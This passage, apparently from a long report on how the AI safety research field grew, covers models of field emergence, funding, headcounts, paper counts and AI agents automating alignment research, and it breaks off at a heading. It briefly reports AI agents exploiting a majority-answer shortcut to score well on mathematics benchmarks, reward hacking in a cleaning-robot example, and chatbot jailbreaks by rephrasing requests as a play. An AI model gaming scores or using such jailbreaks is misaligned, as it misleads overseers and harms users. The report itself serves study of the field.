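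A field usually takes a long time to become self-sustaining. Researchers who studied technology-focused academic fields found eight that had become established, a median of 18 years after somebody first deliberately worked on them. Genetic circuits, which engineers build from genes to control what a cell does, took 5 years. Clean meat, which is grown from animal cells, took 63, counting from when Willem van Eelen began working on it in the 1950s. The other six took between 16 and 26 years. The median leaves out fields that never became established, so it is too optimistic as a forecast for a field that is just starting.

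### A model borrowed from epidemics

Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, adapted a model of how diseases spread. They divided the people who might work in a field into four groups. S is the number of susceptible people, who could take up the subject but have not yet done so. E is the number of exposed people, who are learning it but have not published on it. I is the number of adopters, who publish on it and can pass it on to others, and R is the number who have stopped. N is the total. The groups change over time as follows:

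dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE − ρEI/N

dI/dt = κE + ρEI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

New susceptible people, such as students in neighbouring subjects, arrive at a rate Λ. β measures how often contact with an adopter leads someone to start learning the subject. An apprenticeship lasts 1/κ years on average, though further contact with adopters can shorten it at a rate set by ρ. Adopters stay active for 1/γ years.

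While nearly everyone is still susceptible, each adopter brings in R₀ = β/γ people over her active years. A later adopter brings in only R₀ × S/N, where S/N is the share of the population still susceptible, because many of the people she meets have already joined or left. Bettencourt and colleagues estimated R₀ at 3.2 for quantum computing, so an adopter brings in about three people at first but only one when 31 per cent of the population is still susceptible. Below that level, the number of active researchers soon starts to fall unless enough new susceptible people arrive.

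Legibility and prestige could plausibly change the model's parameters, though neither is a variable in it. A clear introduction should raise β and shorten the apprenticeship. Prestige should also raise β, and it may raise Λ by drawing more students into neighbouring subjects. Neither legibility nor prestige can have much effect once few susceptible people remain.

Bettencourt and colleagues fitted the model to the number of authors in six fields: cosmological inflation (a theorized period of extremely fast expansion in the early universe), cosmic strings (hypothetical defects in space from the early universe), prions (misfolded proteins that cause diseases such as BSE), H5N1 bird flu, carbon nanotubes and quantum computing. They found that the number of new papers each year was roughly proportional to the number of new authors raised to a power α. If α is above 1, the number of papers per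 new author rises as more people enter.

| Field | Average apprenticeship (years) | People each adopter brings in at first (R₀) | Papers when the number of new authors doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 5.0 | 64 | × 2.4 |
| Cosmic strings | 4.0 | 2.6 | × 2.2 |
| Prions | 4.5 | 1.9 | × 1.7 |
| H5N1 bird flu | 1.4 | 2.4 | × 1.8 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 2.0 | 9.7 | × 2.5 |
| Quantum computing | 2.4 | 3.2 | × 2.6 |

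The figure for quantum computing applies only after about 1995. Before then, doubling the number of new authors only doubled the number of papers. This changed when Peter Shor and Lov Grover published algorithms that showed what a quantum computer could do, and experimenters ran the first of them on real systems. Researchers already had a reason to care about the subject, and this work gave them places to start. This looks like an effect of legibility, though Bettencourt and colleagues suspect that heavy funding and media attention also contributed.

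The model's very close fit to the data is limited evidence for it, because the model has nine adjustable numbers, counting the starting sizes of the groups, and could probably fit most smooth curves. The number of authors writing about cosmological inflation rose in almost a straight line for more than 20 years, and the model matched this mainly by assuming that the population of possible recruits grew by 7 per cent a year. The R₀ of 64 is therefore a poor measure of how persuasive cosmologists were. The model also predicted that growth in quantum computing would begin to level off within five to ten years, but the field expanded greatly in the 2010s as companies began building the machines.

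The model also leaves out part of the feedback. Adopters convert susceptible people, but they do not increase the rate at which susceptible people arrive. In practice, a well-known textbook or a new professorship might increase that rate. Bettencourt and colleagues suggest adding a link between adopters and arrivals in future work.

### What an early push is worth

Simple arithmetic shows how much a push to a growing field can achieve. Suppose that a field has 1,000 researchers and grows by 25 per cent a year, and that a fellowship programme brings in another 100 people at once. The field would have reached 1,100 anyway after

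ln(1.10)/ln(1.25) = 0.43 years

or about five months. If growth continues at 25 per cent, the field stays five months ahead of where it would have been, and 10 per cent larger. After ten years it has about 10,240 researchers instead of 9,310.

No field can grow like that forever. Suppose instead that funders will never pay for more than 10,000 researchers, and that growth slows as the field approaches this limit. If growth follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, the ratio of filled places to empty ones grows at a constant rate, here 25 per cent a year. The extra 100 people raise the ratio from 1,000/9,000 to 1,100/8,900, which puts the field nearly six months ahead. As growth slows, this lead makes less difference to the field's size.

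| Years after the push | Extra researchers if growth continues | Extra researchers if the limit is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| 5 | 305 (10%) | 207 (8%) |
| 10 | 931 (10%) | 266 (5%) |
| 20 | 8,674 (10%) | 87 (1%) |

If the field's size has a limit, the push makes the field grow earlier but doesn't change its final size. It still adds about 4,300 researcher-years of work, nine-tenths of them in the first 20 years. The value of that work depends on how soon people need the results.

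A funder could instead raise the growth rate for a while. After three years of growth at 30 per cent, a field with no limit on its size would be (1.30/1.25)³ = 1.125 times as large as it would have been at 25 per cent. This lead of about 12 per cent equals roughly six months of ordinary growth. After ten years at the higher rate, the lead would be 48 per cent. A textbook that attracts a few more people every year can therefore enlarge the field more than one large intake of fellows, provided that the field is still far from its limit.

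### Ord's argument about timing

If growth compounds, a young field might do best to spend most of its effort on recruiting and leave the research for later. The philosopher Toby Ord (2014) argues for something close to this in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, which is about work to prevent human extinction and other permanent catastrophes.

Ord's main reason for delaying research is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone could spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer and then learn that a different risk mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. They would have achieved more by waiting until they had a clearer idea of what to do.

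But some kinds of work are more valuable early. One is course setting, which means checking whether a group is working on the right thing and redirecting it if not. A change of course is worth more the longer people can benefit from it. The same is true of self-improvement, such as getting a degree or making an organisation more efficient. Growth is valuable early because it compounds, and Ord thinks an hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Finally, some research has serial depth. Its stages have to happen in order, so adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord is least certain about this last point.

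He concludes that people should mostly choose a direction, build skills and recruit in the early years, and do more research on specific dangers later. He finds it plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction could have ten times the value. These are rough guesses that he does not derive from a model.

Explaining a problem clearly can help the field grow, because it brings in people who may later train others. The attempt can also help set the field's course if it shows that the problem was badly chosen. But Ord's point about nearsightedness also applies to work on legibility, because a popular benchmark commits researchers to one version of a problem, perhaps years before anyone knows whether it is the right one. A field that saves money or trains versatile people can change its priorities more easily.

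Ord accepts that a field may need some specific research early to earn academic credibility, and that a movement would struggle to survive if its subject stayed too abstract. Cryonics gives his caveat some support, because its advocates sought publicity before they had done much technical work. So early papers could be worth writing even if their results do not last, because they give the subject legitimacy and show newcomers what work on it looks like.

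When Ord wrote, a survey of experts had put the median date for human-level AI at 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. The case for growth is weaker if the danger is closer. A student who needs four years of training can do little about a problem that people must solve in three. Ord later added an argument from his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt for doing some direct research early. If the danger arrives sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it by then, so each additional early researcher will have made more difference.

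### Too few mentors and too many people

A field can grow only as fast as it can train people. At 25 per cent a year, it almost doubles in three years. If everyone who joins needs three years of training, each person already in the field must on average be training about one other. In practice some researchers take no students, so the rest must take several. The forum post *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* calls for more than doubling the growth rate of AI safety. If the field is growing by 25 per cent a year, that would mean growth of more than 50 per cent a year and more than two trainees for every existing researcher. Hiring experienced people from other fields reduces this burden, but they are expensive to attract.

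Faster recruitment may therefore mean worse training. Ord also warns that rapid growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

Some problems cannot make use of many people, however well a field trains them. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives rough estimates, produced with the help of language models, of the work behind several large undertakings. Rocketry took 3.3 to 3.7 million person-years up to the end of the Apollo programme, most of it after the US government decided to pay for a Moon landing. P versus NP has received only about 3,000 to 6,000 person-years since 1971, because few people both can and want to work on something so abstract. AI safety has received between 3,600 and 27,000. This range is wide mainly because the language models produced different figures for how far to scale up an existing count of safety researchers.

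The writer thinks that most of AI safety resembles ordinary engineering, where many people can each fix a few faults. If so, field growth should help a good deal. If progress depends on a few very abstract discoveries, a tenfold increase in researchers might add only a handful who can help make them.

### How large fields treat new ideas

Growth can also make it harder for researchers to notice good work. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that citations became more concentrated as a subject grew. When electrical and electronic engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 1 per cent received 8.6 per cent of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7 per cent, while the less cited half's share fell from 43.7 per cent to just over 20 per cent.

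The same papers also stayed at the top for longer in larger subjects. Chu and Evans ranked the 50 most cited papers in each subject and found that the correlation between consecutive years' rankings was about 0.25 in subjects with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in those with 100,000. They also measured how often a new paper was disruptive, meaning that later authors tended to cite it without citing the work it had built on. In their fitted model, the share of disruptive papers falls from 49 per cent at 1,000 papers a year to 27 per cent at 10,000 and 13 per cent at 100,000.

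Chu and Evans propose two explanations. Readers with too many papers save time by judging each one by its relation to famous work, so authors present their ideas as extensions of well-known papers. New ideas also compete with one another. In a small field, a good idea can spread gradually as people find it in other papers' references. In a very large one, so many ideas arrive at once that few people follow any of them long enough for it to spread. Papers that reached the most cited 0.1 per cent took a median of nine years to get there in small fields but less than a year in the largest, which suggests that ideas in the largest fields no longer spread gradually.

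If this is right, growth helps the field as a whole but can hurt new problems within it. Outsiders can easily recognise a large field, and joining it is respectable. But inside the field, a problem is legible mainly if it resembles well-known work, and much of the prestige goes to people who work close to the established papers. A student with an unfamiliar problem might have found more attentive readers when the field was small.

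Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, consider another explanation for the correlation, in which young fields try many approaches, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because of it. The stable list of famous papers would then be a cause of growth and a sign of success. They found that size had an effect even after controlling for time, and that experienced researchers cited the famous papers more often as their fields grew. These findings make it more likely that size is the cause, but don't rule out the alternative.

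AI safety is still a small field by these standards, but its researchers compete for reviewers and readers with everyone else at the three leading machine-learning conferences, which accepted about 12,000 papers in 2025. The size of machine learning as a whole may therefore already make it harder for an unfamiliar safety problem to get attention.

A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), suggests an exception for tools and breakthroughs that a single researcher or small laboratory can check. The gene-editing method CRISPR and deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, both spread quickly through large fields. People could try these methods themselves, so they did not have to trust the inventors. A clear test of success may therefore matter more as a field grows, because overworked readers have less time for anything they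 cannot test quickly.

### What changes when AI systems do the research

AI systems remove some of these limits. A company that wants more research done can pay for computing power to run more AI agents instead of waiting years for students to finish their training. An agent has no career to advance by choosing a prestigious subject, and it can start on a new subject without giving up an old one. But people still choose the agents' problems, so prestige can influence the work indirectly. Legibility affects the work more directly, because somebody has to judge what the agents produce.

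The most detailed outside evidence on AI research labour at a leading company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

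The estimate depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Other reasonable choices give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models gives 1.4 times (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR also had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

These figures measure how fast the models improve at well-specified tasks, not how much faster safety research has become. A company can make models better at passing tests without learning much about whether they are safe, and Anthropic's index would not show the difference.

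The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* why safety research might benefit less. People judge "number-go-up" research, which includes much of the work of making models more capable, by whether a score improved. In what he calls normal science, they judge whether an experiment is informative or a proof is correct. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasting, they can do little except think about the argument, and they have a much poorer record of reaching agreement. Safety research includes a lot of normal science but also a fair amount of conceptual research.

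A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that companies can ultimately check whether they have made AI more capable by looking at revenue, but people have only their own fallible judgement to tell whether an AI system is aligned.

Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful. He expects automation to work best where people can check results with experiments or formal proofs, and he thinks agents could then do a huge amount of this research to help people automate the rest. For example, they could test ways of detecting deception, or study how a model trained on easy-to-check tasks behaves on harder ones. His plan depends on the easily checked work helping with the conceptual work, and on having enough time for both.

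### Whether measurable tasks are automated first

Two experiments at Anthropic support the idea that AI first takes over research with a clear measure of success. In the scalable-oversight experiment described earlier, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) scored each method by the fraction it closed of the performance gap between the weak model and a properly trained strong one. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The AI agents reached 0.97 in five days.

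Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten faults in small models, including deception, flattery and invented facts, chosen partly because public benchmarks already existed for them. They also collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, since the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

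Both teams picked problems they could score, so their results cannot show that agents fail at other problems. If an agent produced an excellent new definition of honesty, people would have trouble proving its quality. The order in which tasks seem to be automated may therefore partly depend on what researchers can measure.

The experiments also show that not every step needs its own score. The agents read earlier papers, proposed ideas and decided which to try, and nobody graded those decisions separately. A single trustworthy score at the end was enough to make the agents useful. Chen and colleagues found that starting their agents from a human researcher's idea did not improve the results, perhaps because the agents began with a broad survey of the literature. Wen and colleagues, however, got much better results when they gave each agent a different direction to explore. Without these directions,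 their agents soon converged on a few similar approaches, as the human entrants to ARC's contest had done.

Agents already do some work that has no exact score, too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree about success, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. In its sketch of an early stage of automation, agents try to improve scores, build test environments and monitor other models for bad behaviour, while people choose the goals, judge whether results will hold outside the experiment and decide whether the overall evidence shows that a model is safe. Building a test environment involves many fuzzy decisions, but people can often tell whether the result is good. The claim therefore seems roughly right if "a clear measure of success" includes anything that people can check reliably and with little effort.

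A clear measure can still mislead researchers. On a set of mathematics problems, Wen and colleagues' agents found that the most common answer was often correct, so they could score well without solving the problem the researchers cared about. One of the agents' best methods worked on mathematics but failed on computer code. Chen and colleagues made such shortcuts harder by using several benchmarks for each fault and hiding another from the agents. They found that agents working on only one benchmark did not produce a method that generalised.

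Suppose that people spend 100 hours on problems with a good score and 100 hours on problems without one. If agents then add 900 hours to the scored problems, the unscored problems' share of the total falls from half to 9 per cent, even though people still spend 100 hours on them. If everyone working on the scored problems moves to the unscored ones, the hours spent there double to 200, but that is still only 18 per cent of the total.

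Wen and colleagues hope people will move in this way, because working on well-specified problems leaves less time for vaguer and riskier ones. But changing subject is still difficult for people. Someone who is good at improving benchmark scores may not be good at deciding what a benchmark should measure.

The skills the field needs may also change. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing the evaluations that AI agents work on. The researcher David Africa recommends hiring people who can build tools for AI systems or direct them well, and perhaps people with management experience. A good benchmark could now attract thousands of hours of agents' work within days, without a new generation of students.

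Someone still has to read the results. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the agents produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them, so each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before seeing any results. Another AI system then compared the paper with the code.

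## Why AI safety grew

Far more people work on AI safety now than ten years ago, and the number of papers has risen faster than the number of people. The difference in growth rates gives some idea of where the growth came from, but the causes are harder to identify because several likely ones occurred within a few months of each other in late 2022 and 2023.

### Counting people

The estimate of 600 technical researchers in 2025 comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). In 2022 he had counted about 300, plus 100 people in policy, governance and advocacy. By 2025 there were 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy. The number of technical researchers therefore doubled in three years, growing 26 per cent a year, while the whole field grew from 400 to 1,100 people, or 40 per cent a year.

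McAleese also fitted growth curves to the years 2010 to 2025 and got lower rates: 21 per cent a year for technical staff, 24 per cent for technical organisations and about 30 per cent for the rest of the field. Growth was slow until about 2020, so the 15-year average is below the recent rate. McAleese also assumed that every organisation has had its present staff since it opened. For example, he counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This assumption inflates the early figures and makes later growth look smaller. *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* gives a growth rate of 28 per cent a year from his older model, in which he assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily.

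The 26 per cent figure, by contrast, overstates growth, because the 2025 list includes organisations that McAleese missed in 2022. The technical organisations on the new list that already existed in 2022 have 386 staff in total, by his figures. If they had all been that large in 2022, technical work would have grown by only 16 per cent a year. Most were probably smaller, so the true rate may lie between 16 and 26 per cent.

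Both totals are probably too low. McAleese counted 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, but a member of the center put the number at about 18. He counted 50 at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), but according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the institute has recruited more than 100, some of whom may have joined after his count. In a more recent newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) gives a rougher estimate, suggesting that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Even if the true number is twice McAleese's, the field has grown more slowly than the leading AI companies. OpenAI, for example, grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025.

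About 40 per cent of the people on McAleese's list work in organisations younger than ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. In technical work, organisations that opened in 2023 or later employ 243 of the 604 people he counts. The largest are the AI Security Institute, METR with 31 people, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, with 29. The proportion is about the same in non-technical work, where British, European and American government bodies employ 85 of the people at new organisations. Not all of these jobs were new, since METR, for example, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center.

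### Counting papers

Papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences grew much faster. These are the yearly results of the language-model classification described earlier:

| Year | AI safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
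| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Two conferences in 2026 accepted more safety papers than all three did in 2025.

The number of safety papers rose 7.4-fold between 2023 and 2025, mostly because safety made up a larger share of the papers the conferences accepted. That share roughly quadrupled, while the total number of accepted papers grew 1.85-fold (3.98 × 1.85 = 7.4). If the share had stayed at 1.5 per cent, the conferences would have accepted about 187 safety papers in 2025 instead of 744.

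The share of papers on AI safety was already rising before ChatGPT, but more slowly, by 42 per cent a year between 2019 and 2022. At that rate it would have reached 2.8 per cent in 2025, or about 340 papers. But the 2019 figure is based on only nine papers, and starting the trend in 2020 lowers the prediction to 1.5 per cent, or about 185 papers. Either way, the earlier trend predicts fewer than half of the safety papers published in 2025.

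Some of this growth may be a change of labels. The classifier uses only titles and abstracts, and the boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects such as reliability and fairness is unclear. For example, if a researcher studied in 2019 how tiny changes to a photograph can fool an image-recognition model, the classifier might well label her paper as reliability. If she now studies how odd strings of text can make a chatbot explain how to build a bomb, it would probably label her new paper as safety. The count of safety researchers would then rise by one, although her research had changed only slightly.

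### Who wrote the additional papers

Most of the additional papers came from people outside the dedicated safety organisations and their funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a verified link to one of these groups, through the authors' affiliations or acknowledgements. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text had such a link. Linked papers rose by 145 and other papers by 800.

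A single paper would move the 2019 percentage by 11 points, so it is better to compare 2026 with all the earlier years together. About 450 of the roughly 1,350 safety papers from 2019 to 2025 had a link, or one in three, compared with fewer than one in six in 2026. The search uses a fixed list of organisations, so it may miss new ones. Correcting for the affiliations it overlooks at listed organisations would raise the 2026 share only from 16 to about 17 per cent.

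The number of papers could grow so much faster than the number of staff because McAleese counted people at organisations that work on AI safety, while most of the new authors work elsewhere. He wrote that the number of people working on safety in universities had probably grown faster than the number in new organisations.

An explanation of the growth therefore has to cover two groups. The first is people in jobs created for safety work. The second, which is larger at least by number of papers, consists mainly of researchers who could have written about something else.

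### A book, a letter and a list of problems

The first events that might have attracted either group came between 2014 and 2016. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had long argued that a highly intelligent machine could be dangerous without being malicious. In a 2003 paper, he imagined a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into them. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the argument at length. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it, and it made the problem legible to many people outside research. But the book did not give machine-learning researchers an experiment to run, even if it persuaded them.

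In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Stephen Hawking signed it, as did many leading AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI. An accompanying document listed research questions for computer scientists, economists and lawyers. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million in August, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*. Nearly 300 teams applied for the first grants, and 37 received a total of about $7 million.

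Researchers risked little by signing the letter, since it emphasized the benefits of AI and did not mention extinction. Other prominent people thought the worry was premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the most deliberate attempt to make the subject legible to machine-learning researchers. The six worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They set superintelligence aside and wrote about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Their main example is a robot that cleans an office.

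The robot may knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way and nobody told it to avoid breaking vases (negative side effects). If its designers reward it whenever it sees no mess, it may turn off its cameras (reward hacking). It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask a person about every object (scalable oversight). It needs to try new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in a factory may be dangerous in an office (distributional shift).

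Each problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is legible in most respects. Amodei and colleagues described the problems in the standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. A reader can see why a robot shouldn't break a vase without holding any view about the distant future. The paper also gives researchers places to start by reviewing earlier work on each problem and proposing experiments. It gives less guidance on how to test whether a solution works. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind provided some tests in the form of small grid-shaped puzzles, where a program could score well on the visible reward but badly on a hidden measure of safety.

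*What just happened?*, a critical history by a former OpenAI employee, describes the paper as an early step in a wider move towards practical and experimental work, but gives Christiano more credit for that move. He argued on his blog that developers might well build very capable AI from methods they already had, without any new insight into intelligence. If he was right, people could usefully study alignment on existing systems.

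Also in 2016, Stuart Russell founded CHAI at Berkeley with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. Russell co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, so a student who told her department that she wanted to work on alignment could now point to a well-known supervisor.

### Supporters and sceptics in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and its more capable model GPT-4 the following March. That month the Future of Life Institute published another letter, which asked laboratories to pause training stronger models for six months. Bengio signed it. On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, along with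 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The two men had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who called such fears "preposterously ridiculous". Both sides therefore had prestigious researchers, but after May 2023 it was much harder than in 2015 to dismiss people who worried about human extinction as knowing little about AI.

Academics describe a large change in attitudes over these years. David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote the subject off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel toward someone trying to convert them to a religion. She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says that academia is "not hurting for students". Their accounts suggest that AI safety gained legitimacy and prestige in quick succession,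 but these are the impressions of two people who work in or near the field, and neither gives a date for the change.

### Were clear problems or famous supporters enough?

A clear list of problems does not seem to have been enough to make the field grow. A student who read *Concrete Problems* in her first year would have been publishing by about 2019, but the conferences accepted nine safety papers that year, and the share of safety papers did not reach 1 per cent until 2022.

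The paper may still have had more influence than this suggests. The yearly counts begin in 2019, so they don't show any earlier rise. Work on safe exploration or distributional shift could also count as reliability research rather than safety research. Some of the paper's influence came through people who later trained other researchers. Steinhardt, a doctoral student in 2016, now leads a group at Berkeley, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a student of Russell's, leads one at MIT. McAleese counts nine researchers in the Berkeley group and ten in the MIT group. These groups could supervise some of the students who wanted to enter the field after 2022.

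The early endorsements had similar results. Hawking, Bengio and Hinton signed the 2015 letter, which came with research funding. The 300 applications for the first grants show that academics were willing to describe their work as AI safety, but few such papers reached the leading conferences over the next few years. Most applicants got no grant, some of the funded projects were in law or economics, and some applicants may have only relabeled existing work.

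The share nearly tripled in 2024. The deadlines for that year's papers fell between late September 2023 and May 2024, about 10 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the three deadlines for the 2023 papers, one fell two months before the release and the other two within six months after it, and all three came before the statement on extinction. A project often takes half a year or more, so the 2024 papers are the first that many people could have started in response to either event. But the two events were only six months apart, so yearly counts cannot show which mattered more.

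The size of the jump is a reason to doubt that prestige alone caused it. In the study of scientific prizes, winning topics had 40 per cent more papers than similar topics after ten years, while AI safety's share of papers quadrupled in two years. The comparison is imperfect because prize-winning topics are already respectable. Removing a stigma may have a larger and more sudden effect, since people who were privately interested can all start at once.

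Hinton and Bengio also changed their public positions because of what AI could do. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had once thought it would take 30 to 50 years or more for machines to become smarter than people, but no longer did. Bengio has given a similar account of the months after ChatGPT's release. They would probably not have spoken as they did without this progress in AI, so even if their endorsements brought many people into the field, the progress was part of the cause.

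ChatGPT and its rivals also made safety problems more legible than any paper had. Anyone could see a chatbot refuse a request, then get it to comply by rephrasing the request as a scene in a play. This showed what the problem was and why it might matter. *Concrete Problems* had used an imaginary cleaning robot as its example, but by 2023 a student could test a real system from her own laptop. That year, Andy Zou and colleagues published a method for finding strings of text that make chatbots answer harmful requests, along with a list of about 500 such requests. Researchers could use the list to test new attacks and defences.

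The same systems made the work more tractable. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the funder saw in early 2025 that stronger AI was making experimental safety work easier. It concluded that the field was now limited less by a lack of useful research directions than by a lack of money and talent. A researcher who moved to safety in 2023 may have done so because she could finally see what to do, or because there was finally something useful to do, and the paper counts would be the same in either case.

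### What money can explain

Funding must explain part of the growth in jobs, because organisations can add staff only if someone pays them. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, now one of the largest employers on McAleese's list. Philanthropy also paid for much of the training. In 2019 the funder now called Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students ran in their spare time. The programme became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes about 100 at a time and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. It has also led 48 of the conference papers, more than any other organisation.

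The timing of the grants fits the growth in papers much less well. The funder's grants for technical safety research more than tripled from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, but researchers had submitted all the 2024 papers by May 2024. The FTX Future Fund, one of the field's larger donors in 2022, collapsed with its parent cryptocurrency exchange in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared. The number of safety papers still doubled in 2023 and nearly quadrupled in 2024.

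Authors thanked Open Philanthropy in the acknowledgements of about 5 per cent of the papers, and no other charitable funder in more than 10 papers. Even if many authors forgot to thank their funders, the charities that set out to build the field cannot have paid directly for most of the new work. They may have contributed indirectly, by training people who then influenced their colleagues.

The effect of company money is harder to assess. After ChatGPT, a chatbot that insulted customers or explained how to make poison could lose its developer a lot of money, so companies had reason to hire people who could prevent this. A doctoral student who wanted such a job had good reason to write a safety paper, but her motive would not appear in the acknowledgements. The prospect of a job could therefore explain much of the growth among authors with no visible link to the field. Its effect is also hard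 to separate from that of prestige, because a job at a leading AI company brings both high pay and status.

### The queue to get in

The clearest sign of rising interest is the number of unsuccessful applicants. Transformer reported that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years, nearly tripling each year on average. Technical jobs grew by about a quarter each year. The summer 2026 cohort drew 2,203 applications, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). Applicants could choose more than one track, and three-quarters chose the experimental track while just under a third chose the theoretical one. They may have preferred work with clearer tests of success, but the experimental track also made about three times as many offers.

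| Call | Applications | Accepted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute grants, 2015 | Nearly 300 | 37 | About 12% |
| UK AISI systemic safety grants, first announced in 2024 | Over 300 | 20 | Under 7% |
| UK AISI Alignment Project, 2025 | Over 800 | 60 | Under 8% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |

The grant calls differ in size and subject. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes grants of up to £200,000 for protecting systems that use AI, such as hospitals and financial markets. The Alignment Project offered between £50,000 and £1 million for alignment research. Applications are also an imperfect measure of interest, because one person may apply to several programmes and can now use a language model to help with each form.

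The Alignment Project attracted established researchers from other subjects. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* mentions the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information affect people's incentives and will apply the same tools to AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will work on making the results of training more predictable. The British grants are much smaller than the roughly $4 million that Myers estimates it takes to change a biomedical scientist's direction. They may have been enough because the winners could stay close to their own subjects, because AI safety had become attractive for reasons other than money, or both.

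Open Philanthropy ran a similar call for proposals in early 2025. It planned to spend about $40 million across 21 research areas, and asked for only 300 words at first. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* describes the call as "partly an experiment to understand the demand for funding". Open Philanthropy also encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply, because it had seen many researchers switch to safety and do good work. In total, it made more than 200 technical grants that year, worth nearly four times the planned $40 million, which suggests it found more good proposals than it had expected.

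Each place already has many applicants, so a further rise in interest may mostly add applicants rather than researchers. The number of places depends on money, experienced researchers who can mentor, and people who can decide where the money should go. One survey of the field estimates that fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, three to four times the number of technical jobs that McAleese counted a year earlier. It also found a shortage of senior researchers to supervise them.

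### The surge of money in 2026

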